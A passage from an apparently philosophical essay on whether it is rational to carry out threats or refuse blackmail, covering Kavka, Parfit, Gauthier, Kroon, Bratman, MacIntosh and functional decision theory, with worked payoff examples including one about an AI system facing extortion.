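Kavka was less confident. He considered a policy under which leaders decide whether to retaliate only after an attack, and another under which they retaliate only against military and economic targets far from cities. He accepted that the nuclear adversaries of his day were cautious enough for either policy to deter them. But deterrence must never fail, and a reckless leader might come to power somewhere. Since the Western democracies had taken a long time to recognize the threat from Hitler, Kavka doubted that a government would notice such a leader in time to change its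 policy. He therefore did not think it irrational to rely on the harsher intention, though he admitted that nobody really knows which policies deter better.

Lewis's doubts also apply to blackmail. The lethal case stipulates that the threatener will carry out the threat and that refusing can do no good, which Lewis said a commander could never know. A real victim may doubt both, and so have ordinary reasons to refuse. The view that refusal is irrational applies only to victims who have no such reasons.

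### Schelling's Case

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit describes an example he calls Schelling's Case, in which the target of a threat makes himself immune to it. A robber breaks into Parfit's house and says he will start killing Parfit's children unless Parfit unlocks the safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, since the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught.

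Parfit imagines taking a drug that makes him briefly insane. The robber's threats are now useless, because Parfit won't respond to them sensibly. Parfit also can't call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone and soon leaves. Meanwhile, Parfit beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but his acts under its influence are irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

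Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't work on Parfit. Any theory would then count them as rational, and the example would show nothing. Parfit answered by changing the example so that the robber sees him drink the drug and already knows what it does. Beating the children and burning the manuscripts then have no good effects.

On Gauthier's theory, these acts are still rational because they come from a disposition that is in Parfit's interests. Gauthier would not have to say this if the madman killed himself or his children, since the drug would then have done more harm than good. Parfit found the result very hard to believe. Even Hume, who allowed rational agents almost any aims, required them to try to achieve those aims. Gauthier's theory implies that an agent could be acting rationally even if she were trying to defeat her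 own aims precisely because she thought it irrational to do so.

Gauthier replied that "rationality" was a technical term in both their inquiries, so our intuitions about the case did not matter. This reply was weak because, as Parfit pointed out, he had been asking about rationality in the ordinary sense. Gauthier also claimed to have shown that our ordinary ideas about rationality were mistaken, and he could not show that by giving the word a new meaning.

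Another of Parfit's examples is closer to the case of Fiona, who chooses with a clear head, because it involves no drug. Kate is a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as possible, and she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She thinks that happiness is all that makes her life go well, and that it is irrational to do what is worse for oneself, so by her own standards she acts irrationally each time she overworks. But a weaker desire would make her work boring and leave her worse off overall. Kate chooses freely and knows that each bout of overwork is bad for her, but she still has good reason to remain disposed to do it.

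### Why self-interest can recommend a disposition and not its acts

Parfit was defending the Self-interest Theory, according to which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. Gauthier assumed that people who accept this theory will always choose the best available act, and so will miss out on dispositions that would serve them better. Parfit answered that acquiring a disposition is also an act. If becoming a threat-ignorer is the best thing an agent can do for herself, the Self-interest Theory implies that she should become one.

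Parfit and Gauthier can give a target the same advice before any threat arrives, including advice to take a drug or undergo hypnosis. They disagree only about whether she acts rationally when she later acts on the disposition. In *Your Fatal Threat*, Parfit's example of a threat-ignorer who faces a deadly threat anyway, he thinks she acts irrationally.

In such cases, the Self-interest Theory has the odd consequence that the agent cannot avoid acting irrationally. It would be irrational of Parfit not to take the drug, and once he has taken it he will act irrationally. To the objection that a theory of rationality cannot ask for the impossible, Parfit replies that an agent could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if only her own desires or dispositions stopped her. So a refuser who cannot bring herself to pay could still have paid, in that sense. The strength of her disposition may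 spare her some criticism, but it doesn't make her refusal rational.

Parfit also strengthened Lewis's reply to the charge of inconsistency. Gauthier had said that nobody can accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit denied that the policy requires them. He argued that the agent's intention or disposition protects her, and that the acts are its unwelcome side effects. Someone who accepts a policy despite its side effects can agree that things should be such that those effects occur, without thinking well of them. For example, a patient can accept a treatment that makes her ill without thinking well of the illness.

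A defender of refusal will answer that the comparison with side effects understates how closely the act and the disposition are connected. Doctors may someday find a treatment without the side effect, but an agent who would give in to the threat cannot also have a disposition to refuse that satisfies a very accurate predictor. Parfit can accept this, since he says he must expect to act badly if he adopts the policy. He claims that a bad effect is still bad when it is unavoidable, and that the agent has no reason to want it when the time comes. The two sides disagree about whether the agent has such a reason, and calling the act a side effect does not settle this.

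Gauthier thought it a defect in the Self-interest Theory that being rational could make people worse off. Parfit replied that bad reasoning could also benefit people if someone rewarded it directly, and that nobody would call crazy reasoning rational for that reason. Gauthier agreed about reasoning, which makes it harder for him to treat action differently. He also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory, but Parfit denied that this made it true. Shelly Kagan raised a separate objection to the argument.

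### Whether someone who believes this can become a refuser

Suppose Fiona accepts all this. She wants to be a refuser, but she believes that if the letter came, refusing would be irrational. Kavka thought she could not simply decide to refuse and would need some outside influence to change her. Parfit agreed that she might need drugs or hypnosis, and that becoming a refuser could be easier if she believed refusing to be rational. But she would have to acquire that belief because it was useful, and it is hard to believe something for that reason alone. By 1994 Gauthier had also accepted that a rational agent cannot form some intentions she would benefit from having.

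Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, thought all of them were too pessimistic. He accepted that retaliation would be irrational and that forming the intention to retaliate could be rational, but argued that a fully rational person can form it without corrupting herself.

One easily answered objection is that a rational person must be disposed to act rationally, and someone who intends to retaliate is not. Kroon replied that a person can have a disposition without showing it in every conceivable situation. A glass is fragile even if it would not shatter under some bizarre conditions, and people are rational now even if they would lose their reason if they developed Alzheimer's disease.

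Another argument is that no rational person would deliberately leave herself liable to act irrationally. Kroon imagines Smith, who will become psychotic if her enemies do a certain thing to her, with disastrous consequences for them. They know this and leave her alone. Smith could seek treatment but chooses not to, which seems sensible. However, Smith only expects her psychotic behaviour, as she might expect a stranger's, whereas a deterrer is supposed to intend what she threatens.

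Kroon thought the best argument was close to Kavka's. In this argument, the agent decides what to do if an attack comes by imagining the attack and reasoning from her current beliefs and desires. She sees that retaliating would only add to the misery. A rational person would therefore decide against retaliating, whether the attack was imagined or real.

According to Kroon, this leaves out her emotions. When she imagines the enemy destroying her country, after everything she has done to show how much she cares about it, she becomes angry and wants revenge, even against her own interests. While imagining this, she decides to retaliate, though she knows it would be irrational. Unlike Smith, she can recognize the avenger as herself, because the anger comes from things she cares about now. Her opponents have similar emotions and can see that she might retaliate. She then acquires the weapons and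 removes any procedures that would give her time to reconsider.

Kroon's claim that anger can make a pointless threat believable is psychologically plausible. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, argue that people believe threats of nuclear retaliation, even when retaliating would gain nothing, because humans share a thirst for revenge. This does not show that the angry person is fully rational, which is what Kavka denied. Anger is also hard to control. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, note that emotions can introduce chance into nuclear bargaining in ways that theories of rational cost and benefit would not predict.

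Kroon acknowledged that people are poor judges of how they would behave, since anyone can feel brave while watching a film. He thought imagined anger was more reliable for an attack on the agent's own country than for one on an ally, which was one reason the United States had trouble making its threat to defend Western Europe credible.

Kroon also accepted the surprising consequence that a person's rationality can depend on luck. Two equally clear-headed leaders might form the same intention and differ in no way until their enemies act. One deters her enemy and remains fully rational, while the other is attacked anyway and retaliates in anger, which makes her less than fully rational. Kroon compared this to moral luck, the idea that how good or bad a person is can depend partly on events she does not control.

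Kroon concedes that if the attack came and the agent remained truly rational, she would not retaliate. The threat therefore depends on a real chance that she would stop being rational. Human opponents cannot tell whether she would, and against a nuclear power even a modest chance may deter them. But only an agent who really would stop being rational could deter a predictor who could tell. Such an agent looks much like Kavka's, who has to become less rational to be safe.

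Kroon's method would help Fiona even less. Her blackmailer predicts people very accurately, and anyone who receives the letter has 24 hours to calm down before choosing whether to pay $1,000 or die. Some people might stay angry enough to refuse. But if Fiona believes that refusing would be irrational, and knows that she would probably calm down and pay within a day, the blackmailer will know it too and send the letter. To be safe, she would have to bind herself in advance, find a way to make her anger last, or stop believing that refusing is irrational.

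## The view that a commitment lapses when keeping it would be a disaster

On Gauthier's early view, Fiona is right to refuse, while on Parfit's her refusal is irrational, however useful it was to be a refuser. An obvious compromise is that a commitment gives an agent a real reason to keep it, but that the reason no longer applies when keeping it would be disastrous for her. People treat promises much like this. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house should go even if he would rather stay in bed, but not if his child has just fallen seriously ill.

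Gauthier moved to a view of this kind, partly to deal with one of Parfit's examples. It is hard to say how bad the consequences of keeping a commitment must be before it lapses, and whether a commitment with a known limit still protects anyone.

### Your Fatal Threat

In Parfit's example Your Fatal Threat, two men on a desert island can each tell what the other is disposed to do. One is a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb and hopes to enslave the other man by regularly threatening to explode it. The other man can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, so he becomes one. This ought to keep him safe, because the bomber can see that threats no longer work on him. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other man gives him a coconut.

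Whether the threat-ignorer should hand over the coconut depends on how his disposition is supposed to make his acts rational. Parfit considers three principles:

- **(A)** It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that this would make one's life go better.
- **(B)** It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
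- **(C)** It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

Gauthier once held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason to acquire it. On this view, the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die, which Gauthier accepted, writing "We are unmoved". He later held that people may abandon a disposition once they learn that acquiring it was a mistake. The threat-ignorer learns this when the fatal threat arrives, so the later view does not support ignoring it.

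In a variant of the story, Parfit supposes that the threat-ignorer would have died some time ago without his disposition, perhaps by obeying an order that proved fatal. Acquiring the disposition has made his life go better on the whole, even if it kills him today, so under (B) he should again keep the coconut. Parfit finds this reasoning somewhat appealing for promises, since people who have gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to stay trustworthy even when it becomes a burden, but he sees no sense in dying for a disposition merely because it once saved one's life.

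Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so that the threat-ignorer will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Without this change, one might answer that death is a small loss to a man who would otherwise be a slave. With it, it would be rational for him to try to lose his disposition. Parfit thinks this follows even on Gauthier's theory, since it is in a person's interests to have a further disposition to lose any that becomes disastrous. And if it would be irrational to keep the disposition, Parfit sees no reason why acting on it should be rational.

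That argument is weaker than it looks. In a note, Parfit accepts for the sake of the example that a milder disposition, to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous, would have protected the man less well. But a tendency to lose disastrous dispositions has the same effect as that exception. The bomber could see this tendency too, and would know that a big enough threat would work. The tendency helps the man only once the fatal threat has arrived, whereas a supporter of (B) is concerned with his life as a whole.

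Does each principle support ignoring the threat?

| Version of the case | (A) | (B) | (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original story | Yes | No | No |
| The disposition once saved his life | Yes | Yes | No |
| It once saved his life, and rescuers have landed | Yes | Yes | No |

Only (C) always spares the threat-ignorer. But Gauthier's larger aim was to show that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so leaves the agent worse off, and (C) would undermine that. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating, because others avoid partners they can see will cheat, but it may no longer help when it is time to keep the promise. Someone who could break a promise quickly and in secret would do best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it, and under (C) that would be rational.

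### Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier looks for a rule that would preserve promises without requiring people to destroy themselves. He begins with a story adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better harvesting together than alone. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by returning the help. The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. If at each moment the first farmer does whatever is best for him from then on, he knows he will not return the help, so he cannot sincerely say that he will, and he harvests alone.

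An objector, who Gauthier says might be Parfit, suggests that the farmer should convince himself, falsely, that returning the help would be rational. Gauthier thinks it is a mistake to settle for an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own purpose. He proposes to judge a way of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes when she uses it. This includes the effects of the acts she chooses and of acts she could not perform without it, such as giving a sincere assurance.

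However, not every assurance should bind. Suppose a woman promises to meet someone tomorrow come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks she should break the promise. But it would be too lenient to release people from every commitment that turns out to be a poor bargain. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $100 for something, then learns that the seller would have accepted $50. If he feels free not to pay in such cases, nobody who knows this about him will sell him anything.

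Gauthier therefore has the agent compare, when the time comes to keep a commitment, how well she can expect her life to go if she keeps it with how well it would have gone had she never made it. If keeping it is at least as good, she should keep it, even though breaking it now would be better. If keeping it is worse, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her.

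The buyer has to pay, provided the object is worth $100 to him. The farmer has to help, because harvesting together was better than harvesting alone. The woman with the interview can stay at home and prepare. Someone who has won the million in Kavka's toxin puzzle should drink the toxin, because getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither.

### Why a single threat fails the test

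Gauthier's example of a threat also involves two farmers. They share a lane to the public road and have always maintained it together. One realizes that the other needs the lane so badly that he would maintain it alone, and plans to stop helping. The other threatens to let the lane go to ruin if the first stops.

Suppose the neighbour stops helping anyway. If the threatener keeps his word, he will have no usable lane. If he had never made the threat, he would be maintaining a usable lane alone, which he prefers to having none. His threat therefore fails the test, and he should not carry it out. Since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat.

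The same is true of nearly every threat this debate concerns. An assurance that works gets the agent something she wants, and she then has to give something up in return. She has to carry out a threat only when it has failed to get her what she wanted, and carrying it out adds to her loss.

This test would rule out the nuclear threats that Gauthier had defended in 1984. He admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing, though he would not be altogether unhappy to have been wrong about deterrence. He was more troubled that the test would also rule out some friendly assurances.

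To show this, he adds an element of chance to the harvest. The first farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If the two help each other he gets 8 with a probability of 0.8, but with a probability of 0.2 he is unlucky and gets 0. Giving an assurance and keeping it is therefore worth

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4,

compared with 5 for harvesting alone. The assurance is worth giving. But if he is unlucky, keeping it will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, and the test releases him. All he can sincerely promise is to return the help if his luck is good.

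That is not enough for his neighbour, who gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if he helps and gets nothing in return, and 9 if they harvest separately. The conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to him, so he turns it down. The farmers end up with 5 and 9, although an unconditional promise would have given them expected payoffs of 6.4 and 10.

Gauthier's 1984 theory would have avoided this. It released an agent from an assurance if her circumstances were quite different from those she had envisaged, or if she came to believe that she had lacked good reason to give it, but not merely because a risk she had allowed for came about. He considers returning to that theory but decides against it. He argues that when a threat fails, the threatener learns that making it was not her best course of action, however reasonable it was to believe that it was. If she carried out the threat anyway,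 she would be acting as if she had not learned this. He had earlier dismissed such second thoughts as counting the risk of failure twice.

The new argument isn't decisive. Never having a fire doesn't show that people were wrong to insure their house, even though the premiums bought them nothing. Gauthier can agree, since he doesn't say that the threatener was unreasonable to make her threat. He now thinks her reason for carrying it out must depend on how her gamble actually turned out, whereas in 1984 he thought good odds were enough.

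### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier can still justify carrying out some threats that failed to deter, by evaluating policies instead of single threats. His example is a firm with a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Suppose the policy has saved the firm $10 million by discouraging price cuts, and retaliating against the latest one would cost $3 million with no further benefit to the firm's reputation. Retaliating would leave the firm worse off than if it had never made this particular threat, but still $7 million better off than if it had never had the policy.

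Gauthier thinks the second figure is the relevant one, because the policy required the firm both to make the threat and to carry it out. The firm should therefore retaliate. The same reasoning can apply to a policy of giving assurances, so a farmer who has done well from such a policy over the years could keep an assurance that turned out badly.

But no policy can justify what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic threat", one that would require the agent to bring utter disaster on herself if it failed. Making the threat may have the highest expected value because it is so unlikely to fail, but if it does fail, the harm of carrying it out will exceed everything the policy has gained or could ever gain her. She would then be better off if she had never had the policy, so she will not carry out the threat. Since she knows this beforehand, she cannot sincerely make it. In the earlier numerical example,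 a nation raised its expected value from 0.6 to 0.9 by threatening to retaliate, but would be left with 0 if it had to do so. Under the 1994 test, it cannot sincerely make that threat, so its expected value stays at 0.6.

Gauthier admits that an agent's rationality may prevent her from making a sincere apocalyptic threat that would save her from serious misfortune. He had criticized Kavka's view for leaving rational agents in much the same predicament. He replies that no theory can avoid such difficulties altogether. Under the 1984 theory, an agent could make the threat, but if it failed she would have to continue on a course she knew was leading to disaster. What serves her best before the threat differs from what serves her best afterwards, so Gauthier concludes that no account of her reasons can satisfy her at both times.

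### What the test implies for someone who refuses

Gauthier focuses on people who make threats. He says of their targets only that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of "threat resistance", and that fully rational people might never threaten one another. He does not apply his test to threat resistance, but doing so is easy.

Suppose Fiona has resolved never to pay a blackmailer, and the letter about the curse arrives. If she keeps her resolution, she dies. If she had never made it, she would have received the letter, paid $1,000 and lived. Keeping the resolution leaves her far worse off than never having made it, so on this view it lapses and she should pay. Because she can work this out in advance, she cannot sincerely resolve to refuse deadly threats, and an accurate predictor will send her the letter. Like Carl and Eve, she ends up alive but $1,000 poorer.

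She can still refuse threats that would do her less harm. Suppose her reputation has deterred forty blackmailers who would each have taken $1,000, and a forty-first now demands the same amount, threatening to reveal something that would cost her $15,000. Without the policy, she would have paid $41,000. With it, she loses $15,000, so she should refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail, however, publication would cost her $1,000,000, so she should refuse only if the policy has saved her about that much.

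Refusing threats except when refusal would be a disaster seems sensible, but it would give blackmailers who know about Fiona's policy a reason to make worse threats. A blackmailer could threaten her with harm greater than all the benefit she has ever gained from the policy. If he can predict that she will then pay, he loses nothing by making the bigger threat, because he does not expect it to be carried out.

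Gauthier's test does not always save her life either. Suppose that ten years ago a blackmailer would have taken her money and then killed her, but he left her alone because he knew she would not pay. If she refuses today and dies, she will still have lived ten years longer than she would have without the policy. Keeping the policy therefore passes the test, which implies that she should die rather than pay $1,000. This is Parfit's story of the earlier life saved, and it raises the same problem for the test as for (B), because both compare the agent's whole life with the life she would otherwise have had. Anyone who wanted a middle position because no one should die over $1,000 will find this hard to accept.

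### Bratman's no-regret condition

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a different way to decide when a plan still binds. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009, first published in the 1990s), he is dissatisfied with both resolute and sophisticated choice. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, he finds resolute choice too restrictive because it can prevent people from responding to a new ranking of their options, and he thinks sophisticated choice cannot explain why people should sometimes stick to an intention when they currently prefer something else.

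Bratman instead proposes a "no-regret" condition, which asks an agent to consider how she will feel about having carried out her plan once it is complete. As Hinchman (2017) explains it in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, a plan can rationally withstand later changes in her preferences if she does not expect to regret having followed it.

The condition is easiest to see in cases of temptation. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone who wants to work after dinner and so has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. When a second glass is in front of her, she briefly prefers to drink it. Bratman thinks there is some presumption in favour of her policy, but that a clear present preference normally overrides it. Putting the policy first regardless would be "policy worship". Here, though, she knows that she would regret drinking the second glass and be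 glad if she didn't. This discredits her present preference, so it can be rational to stick to the policy.

In the toxin case, by contrast, someone who drinks will presumably regret it, so the condition does not support drinking. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about this case.

It gives Fiona no support for refusing either. If she pays, she may regret having been the sort of person who gets such letters, but she is unlikely to regret having paid once the letter had come. If she refuses, she will be dead and unable to be glad that she did. The drinker has grounds to distrust her craving for wine because it conflicts with what she wanted before dinner and will want afterwards, but Fiona has always wanted to live. A person who would be ashamed for years of having given in to a blackmailer might have better grounds for refusing, at least if she would survive the refusal.

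Other philosophers dispute whether regret is the right test. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, uses a counterexample to argue that commitment depends on a kind of self-trust, and revises the condition accordingly. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) adds a further source of support for plans. He suggests that people value governing their own lives over time, and that this can give them a reason to follow through on earlier decisions. But he allows other aims to outweigh this reason, and staying alive would surely be one of them for most people.

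### Whether the middle position is stable

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that an agent can always escape Gauthier's test by choosing again. If so, the test is of little use. MacIntosh concludes that both of Gauthier's theories reduce to the ordinary one, under which an act is rational only if the agent expects it to serve her aims best. He calls this the "reversion problem", and had already raised it against the 1984 theory in 1991.

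MacIntosh applies Gauthier's test to the harvest. Once the neighbour has helped, the first farmer can form a new intention to leave for Florida without returning the help. Forming this intention and acting on it will leave him better off than not forming it, so it passes the test. The neighbour can foresee this, so he never helps. MacIntosh thinks the problem is that Gauthier changes how agents judge their acts but leaves their desires unchanged. With the same desires, the farmer has reason to form one intention before the neighbour helps and another afterwards.

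Gauthier's paper contains the beginnings of a reply. He holds that someone who gives a sincere assurance must exclude breaking it from her later deliberations, because intending to consider breaking it would mean intending to break it if that seemed best. A farmer who is weighing a new plan to cheat is already deliberating in a way that his assurance ruled out. MacIntosh reports that Gauthier made a similar point to him in correspondence, that an agent whose commitments revert does not deliberate in the way that would serve her best. MacIntosh agrees, but denies that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. The farmer still needs a reason not to reopen the matter once he has his neighbour's help. Gauthier can truthfully tell him that he is better off than if he had never given his word, but the farmer may wonder why he should make that comparison when he could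 simply leave.

MacIntosh also doubts that Gauthier was right to give up threats. The 1994 theory spares a nation the unlikely disaster of having to retaliate after its threat fails, but it exposes the nation to an attack that it could probably have deterred. Someone who keeps an assurance, like someone who carries out a threat, would do better by breaking her commitment. She at least has the consolation of being better off than if she had never committed herself, which someone who carries out a threat lacks. MacIntosh sees no obvious reason why this consolation should matter more than the high expected value of making the threat, though he concedes that intuitions conflict and calls it "a tough call".

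His complaint has less force in the lethal blackmail case. Fiona's inability to commit herself costs her $1,000, a modest price for never having to die for a policy. The complaint is serious for the man on the island, who would lose his freedom.

Since intuition does not settle the matter, MacIntosh tries to show that Gauthier's 1994 theory contradicts itself. A nation's leaders might be able to have themselves brainwashed into wanting revenge, so that they could sincerely threaten retaliation. MacIntosh argues that the theory requires them to do this, because otherwise they will be attacked, and also forbids it, because they would then intend to do something disastrous. The contradiction is less clear than he suggests, because the brainwashed leaders would want to retaliate, and their intention would therefore be rational given the desires they then had.

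MacIntosh's own theory relies on such a change of desires, as it did in 1991. In the later paper he argues that fully rational agents would need no brainwashing, since their desires would change automatically whenever the change served them, much as beliefs change in response to evidence. He adds that the leaders come to want retaliation only against an enemy whom the threat had made less likely to attack. If they discover that no threat of theirs could have influenced him, they have no reason to retaliate.

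The same limit would apply to Fiona if her desires changed in this way. She would refuse a usually accurate blackmailer who had made a rare mistake about her, even though refusing would kill her. But if she learned that the blackmailer would have cast the curse whether or not she was the kind of person who pays, she would pay the $1,000.

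## The view that the agent chooses a policy even after the threat has arrived

Gauthier, McClennen and MacIntosh each defended keeping a ruinous commitment by appealing to something before the disaster, such as an intention, a plan or a change in what the agent wants. They had to explain why she shouldn't reconsider once the letter has come. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she can reconsider as often as she likes, because refusing is the better choice each time, and she can still want to live.

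This view makes sense only if an agent who imagines choosing differently should also imagine that the blackmailer had made a different prediction. Much of the theory is an attempt to specify when the agent should imagine this.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. In their example, two distant calculators are both computing 6288 + 1048, and it would be a mistake to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stayed the same.

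Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's output would have written something else if the output had been different. Correlation alone does not count. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The two systems also do not need a shared history. Calculators built by humans and by aliens at the far end of the universe would still have to give the same answer to the same sum.

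A good predictor resembles the second calculator. She has a model of the agent in her head, on paper or in a computer, and if the model is accurate, it gives the same output as the agent's reasoning. If the model is only fairly accurate, the link between its output and the agent's reasoning is weaker, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it still exists.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT in nearly the same form. Let *P* be the agent's probabilities, *G* a graph showing what depends on what, *x* what she has observed, and *V* the value of the outcome. E is the expected value, and "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's operator for setting a variable by intervention. Setting a variable changes everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest alone. Each theory recommends the act *a* that maximizes one of these quantities:

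- CDT: E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Observation = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

A CDT agent sets her physical act, whereas an FDT agent sets the output of her decision procedure, and both her act and any accurate prediction of it change to match. Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize this in *Cheating Death in Damascus*: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The variable she sets stands for the result of the calculation she is still doing. This apparent circularity is harmless because she can name the result before she knows it, much as someone adding up a bill can write "total" at the bottom first.

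CDT and FDT also differ in how the agent uses what she has observed. A CDT agent who reads the letter considers only worlds in which the letter came. An FDT agent uses the letter to identify which variable to set, here the output of her procedure on receiving a letter. She still considers worlds in which no letter came, because whether it comes may depend on that output. She knows she is holding a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the worlds she imagines as tools for comparing options, not as beliefs about where she is.

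### The curse, calculated

In the lethal blackmail case, suppose an undisturbed life is worth 0, paying the blackmailer is worth −$1,000, and death is worth −*D*, where *D* is as large as you like. The blackmailer predicts perfectly. Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT, have both received the letter.

| | What the agent imagines changing | Value of "pay" | Value of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
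| Carl | His act and its effects, with the curse already active | −$1,000 | −*D* |
| Fiona | What her procedure outputs on receiving a letter, and everything that depends on it, including the prediction | −$1,000 | 0 |

Fiona's 0 stands for the world in which the blackmailer foresees the refusal and casts nothing. It beats −$1,000, so she refuses.

*D* does not appear in Fiona's row. Against a perfect predictor, the calculation is therefore the same whether the blackmailer threatens her reputation or her life, even if we react differently to a fatal threat. The size of the demand, $1,000 or one dollar, makes no difference either. *D* enters the calculation again once the blackmailer can make mistakes.

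Fiona does not refuse every threat. If the blackmailer curses every house in the street without predicting anything, her output makes no difference to whether the curse comes, so "refuse" is worth −*D* and she pays. Parfit's threat-ignorer would have died in this case, because he was disposed to ignore threats in general.

### Making the fatal situation inconsistent

Since a perfect predictor would never send Fiona a letter, someone who objects that she has chosen to die is describing something that never happens. Defenders of FDT don't regard this as a loophole. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares answers an anonymous correspondent who suspected that problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. He agrees that they have inconsistent branches but says every decision problem does. A deterministic agent considers several options but was only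 ever going to take one, so a full enough description of the agent would rule out the others. On his view, choosing well means being built so that doing the worse thing would be a contradiction.

Soares argues that what an agent would do in a situation that cannot arise still matters, because the predictor has to consider that situation. To decide whether to cast the curse, the blackmailer pictures Fiona with the letter, without yet knowing whether the picture can come true. If the pictured Fiona refuses, it can't, and the blackmailer gives up. Soares suggests that an agent in Fiona's position should reason as though she were not yet sure whether her situation is contradictory. In his words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compared this to backward induction in game theory, which involves working out what players would do at points in a game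 that rational players never reach.

The same exchange includes a case that shows the limits of this sort of control. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter in exactly two cases: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. When the letter arrives, paying would be a sign that the house is sound, so under evidential decision theory (EDT) she pays.

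Carl and Fiona both refuse. Let *t* be the probability of termites. A policy of paying costs *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average, while a policy of refusing costs *t* × $1,000,000. The homeowner's policy controls only when the letter comes. It comes to a sound house if her policy is to pay and to an infested one if her policy is to refuse, but neither policy affects whether the house has termites. The curse is different because the blackmailer casts it only on someone she expects to pay, so Fiona's policy controls whether she is cursed.

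I think most readers would say that this does little to justify a real death, and the defenders' own treatment of error shows why. If the blackmailer is very reliable but not infallible, as in Schwarz's version, a letter can reach an agent who refuses, and her refusal then kills her without making anything inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares still recommend refusing if mistakes are rare enough, but their reason is now that it is "advantageous to be *the kind* of agent that makes such decisions". That is a claim about policies, and it has to be defended without appealing to a contradiction. Critics test it with a case they call Bomb, in which the agent can see that her policy is about to kill her.

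### Why not just commit in advance?

Someone who accepts that refusal is the better policy might still prefer Schelling's remedy, which is to bind oneself beforehand and otherwise do whatever is best at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is a wasteful substitute for deciding well.

The argument begins with a case of Parfit's. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, to be paid in the city. The driver cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. One agent, Carl, knows that he would have nothing to gain by paying once he reached the city, and so would not pay. He therefore cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves him in the desert. Another agent, Fiona, would pay, so she can promise honestly and gets the lift.

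Many people agree with Fiona that the agent should pay the driver, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which most people disagree with her. An agent sees two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the other if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. When both are full, Carl takes both, while Fiona leaves the $1,000 because she values that output at about $990,000 and the output "take both" at about $11,000. Even while looking at the million, she imagines that if her procedure's output were "take both", the box would probably have been empty. If paying the driver is sensible and leaving the $1,000 is foolish, something other than the payoffs must explain the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that it is the framing, perhaps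 because cheating the driver would also be a betrayal.

Carl would bind himself in advance to leave the $1,000, but only if he foresaw the problem. In a case from MIRI's exchange, the chance to commit comes too late. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's source code. He can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. The system has a chance to rewrite itself after he copies the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. A system that follows CDT recognizes that rewriting itself cannot change his copy, so it has no reason to bind itself to refuse, and it pays. An FDT system refuses without rewriting itself.

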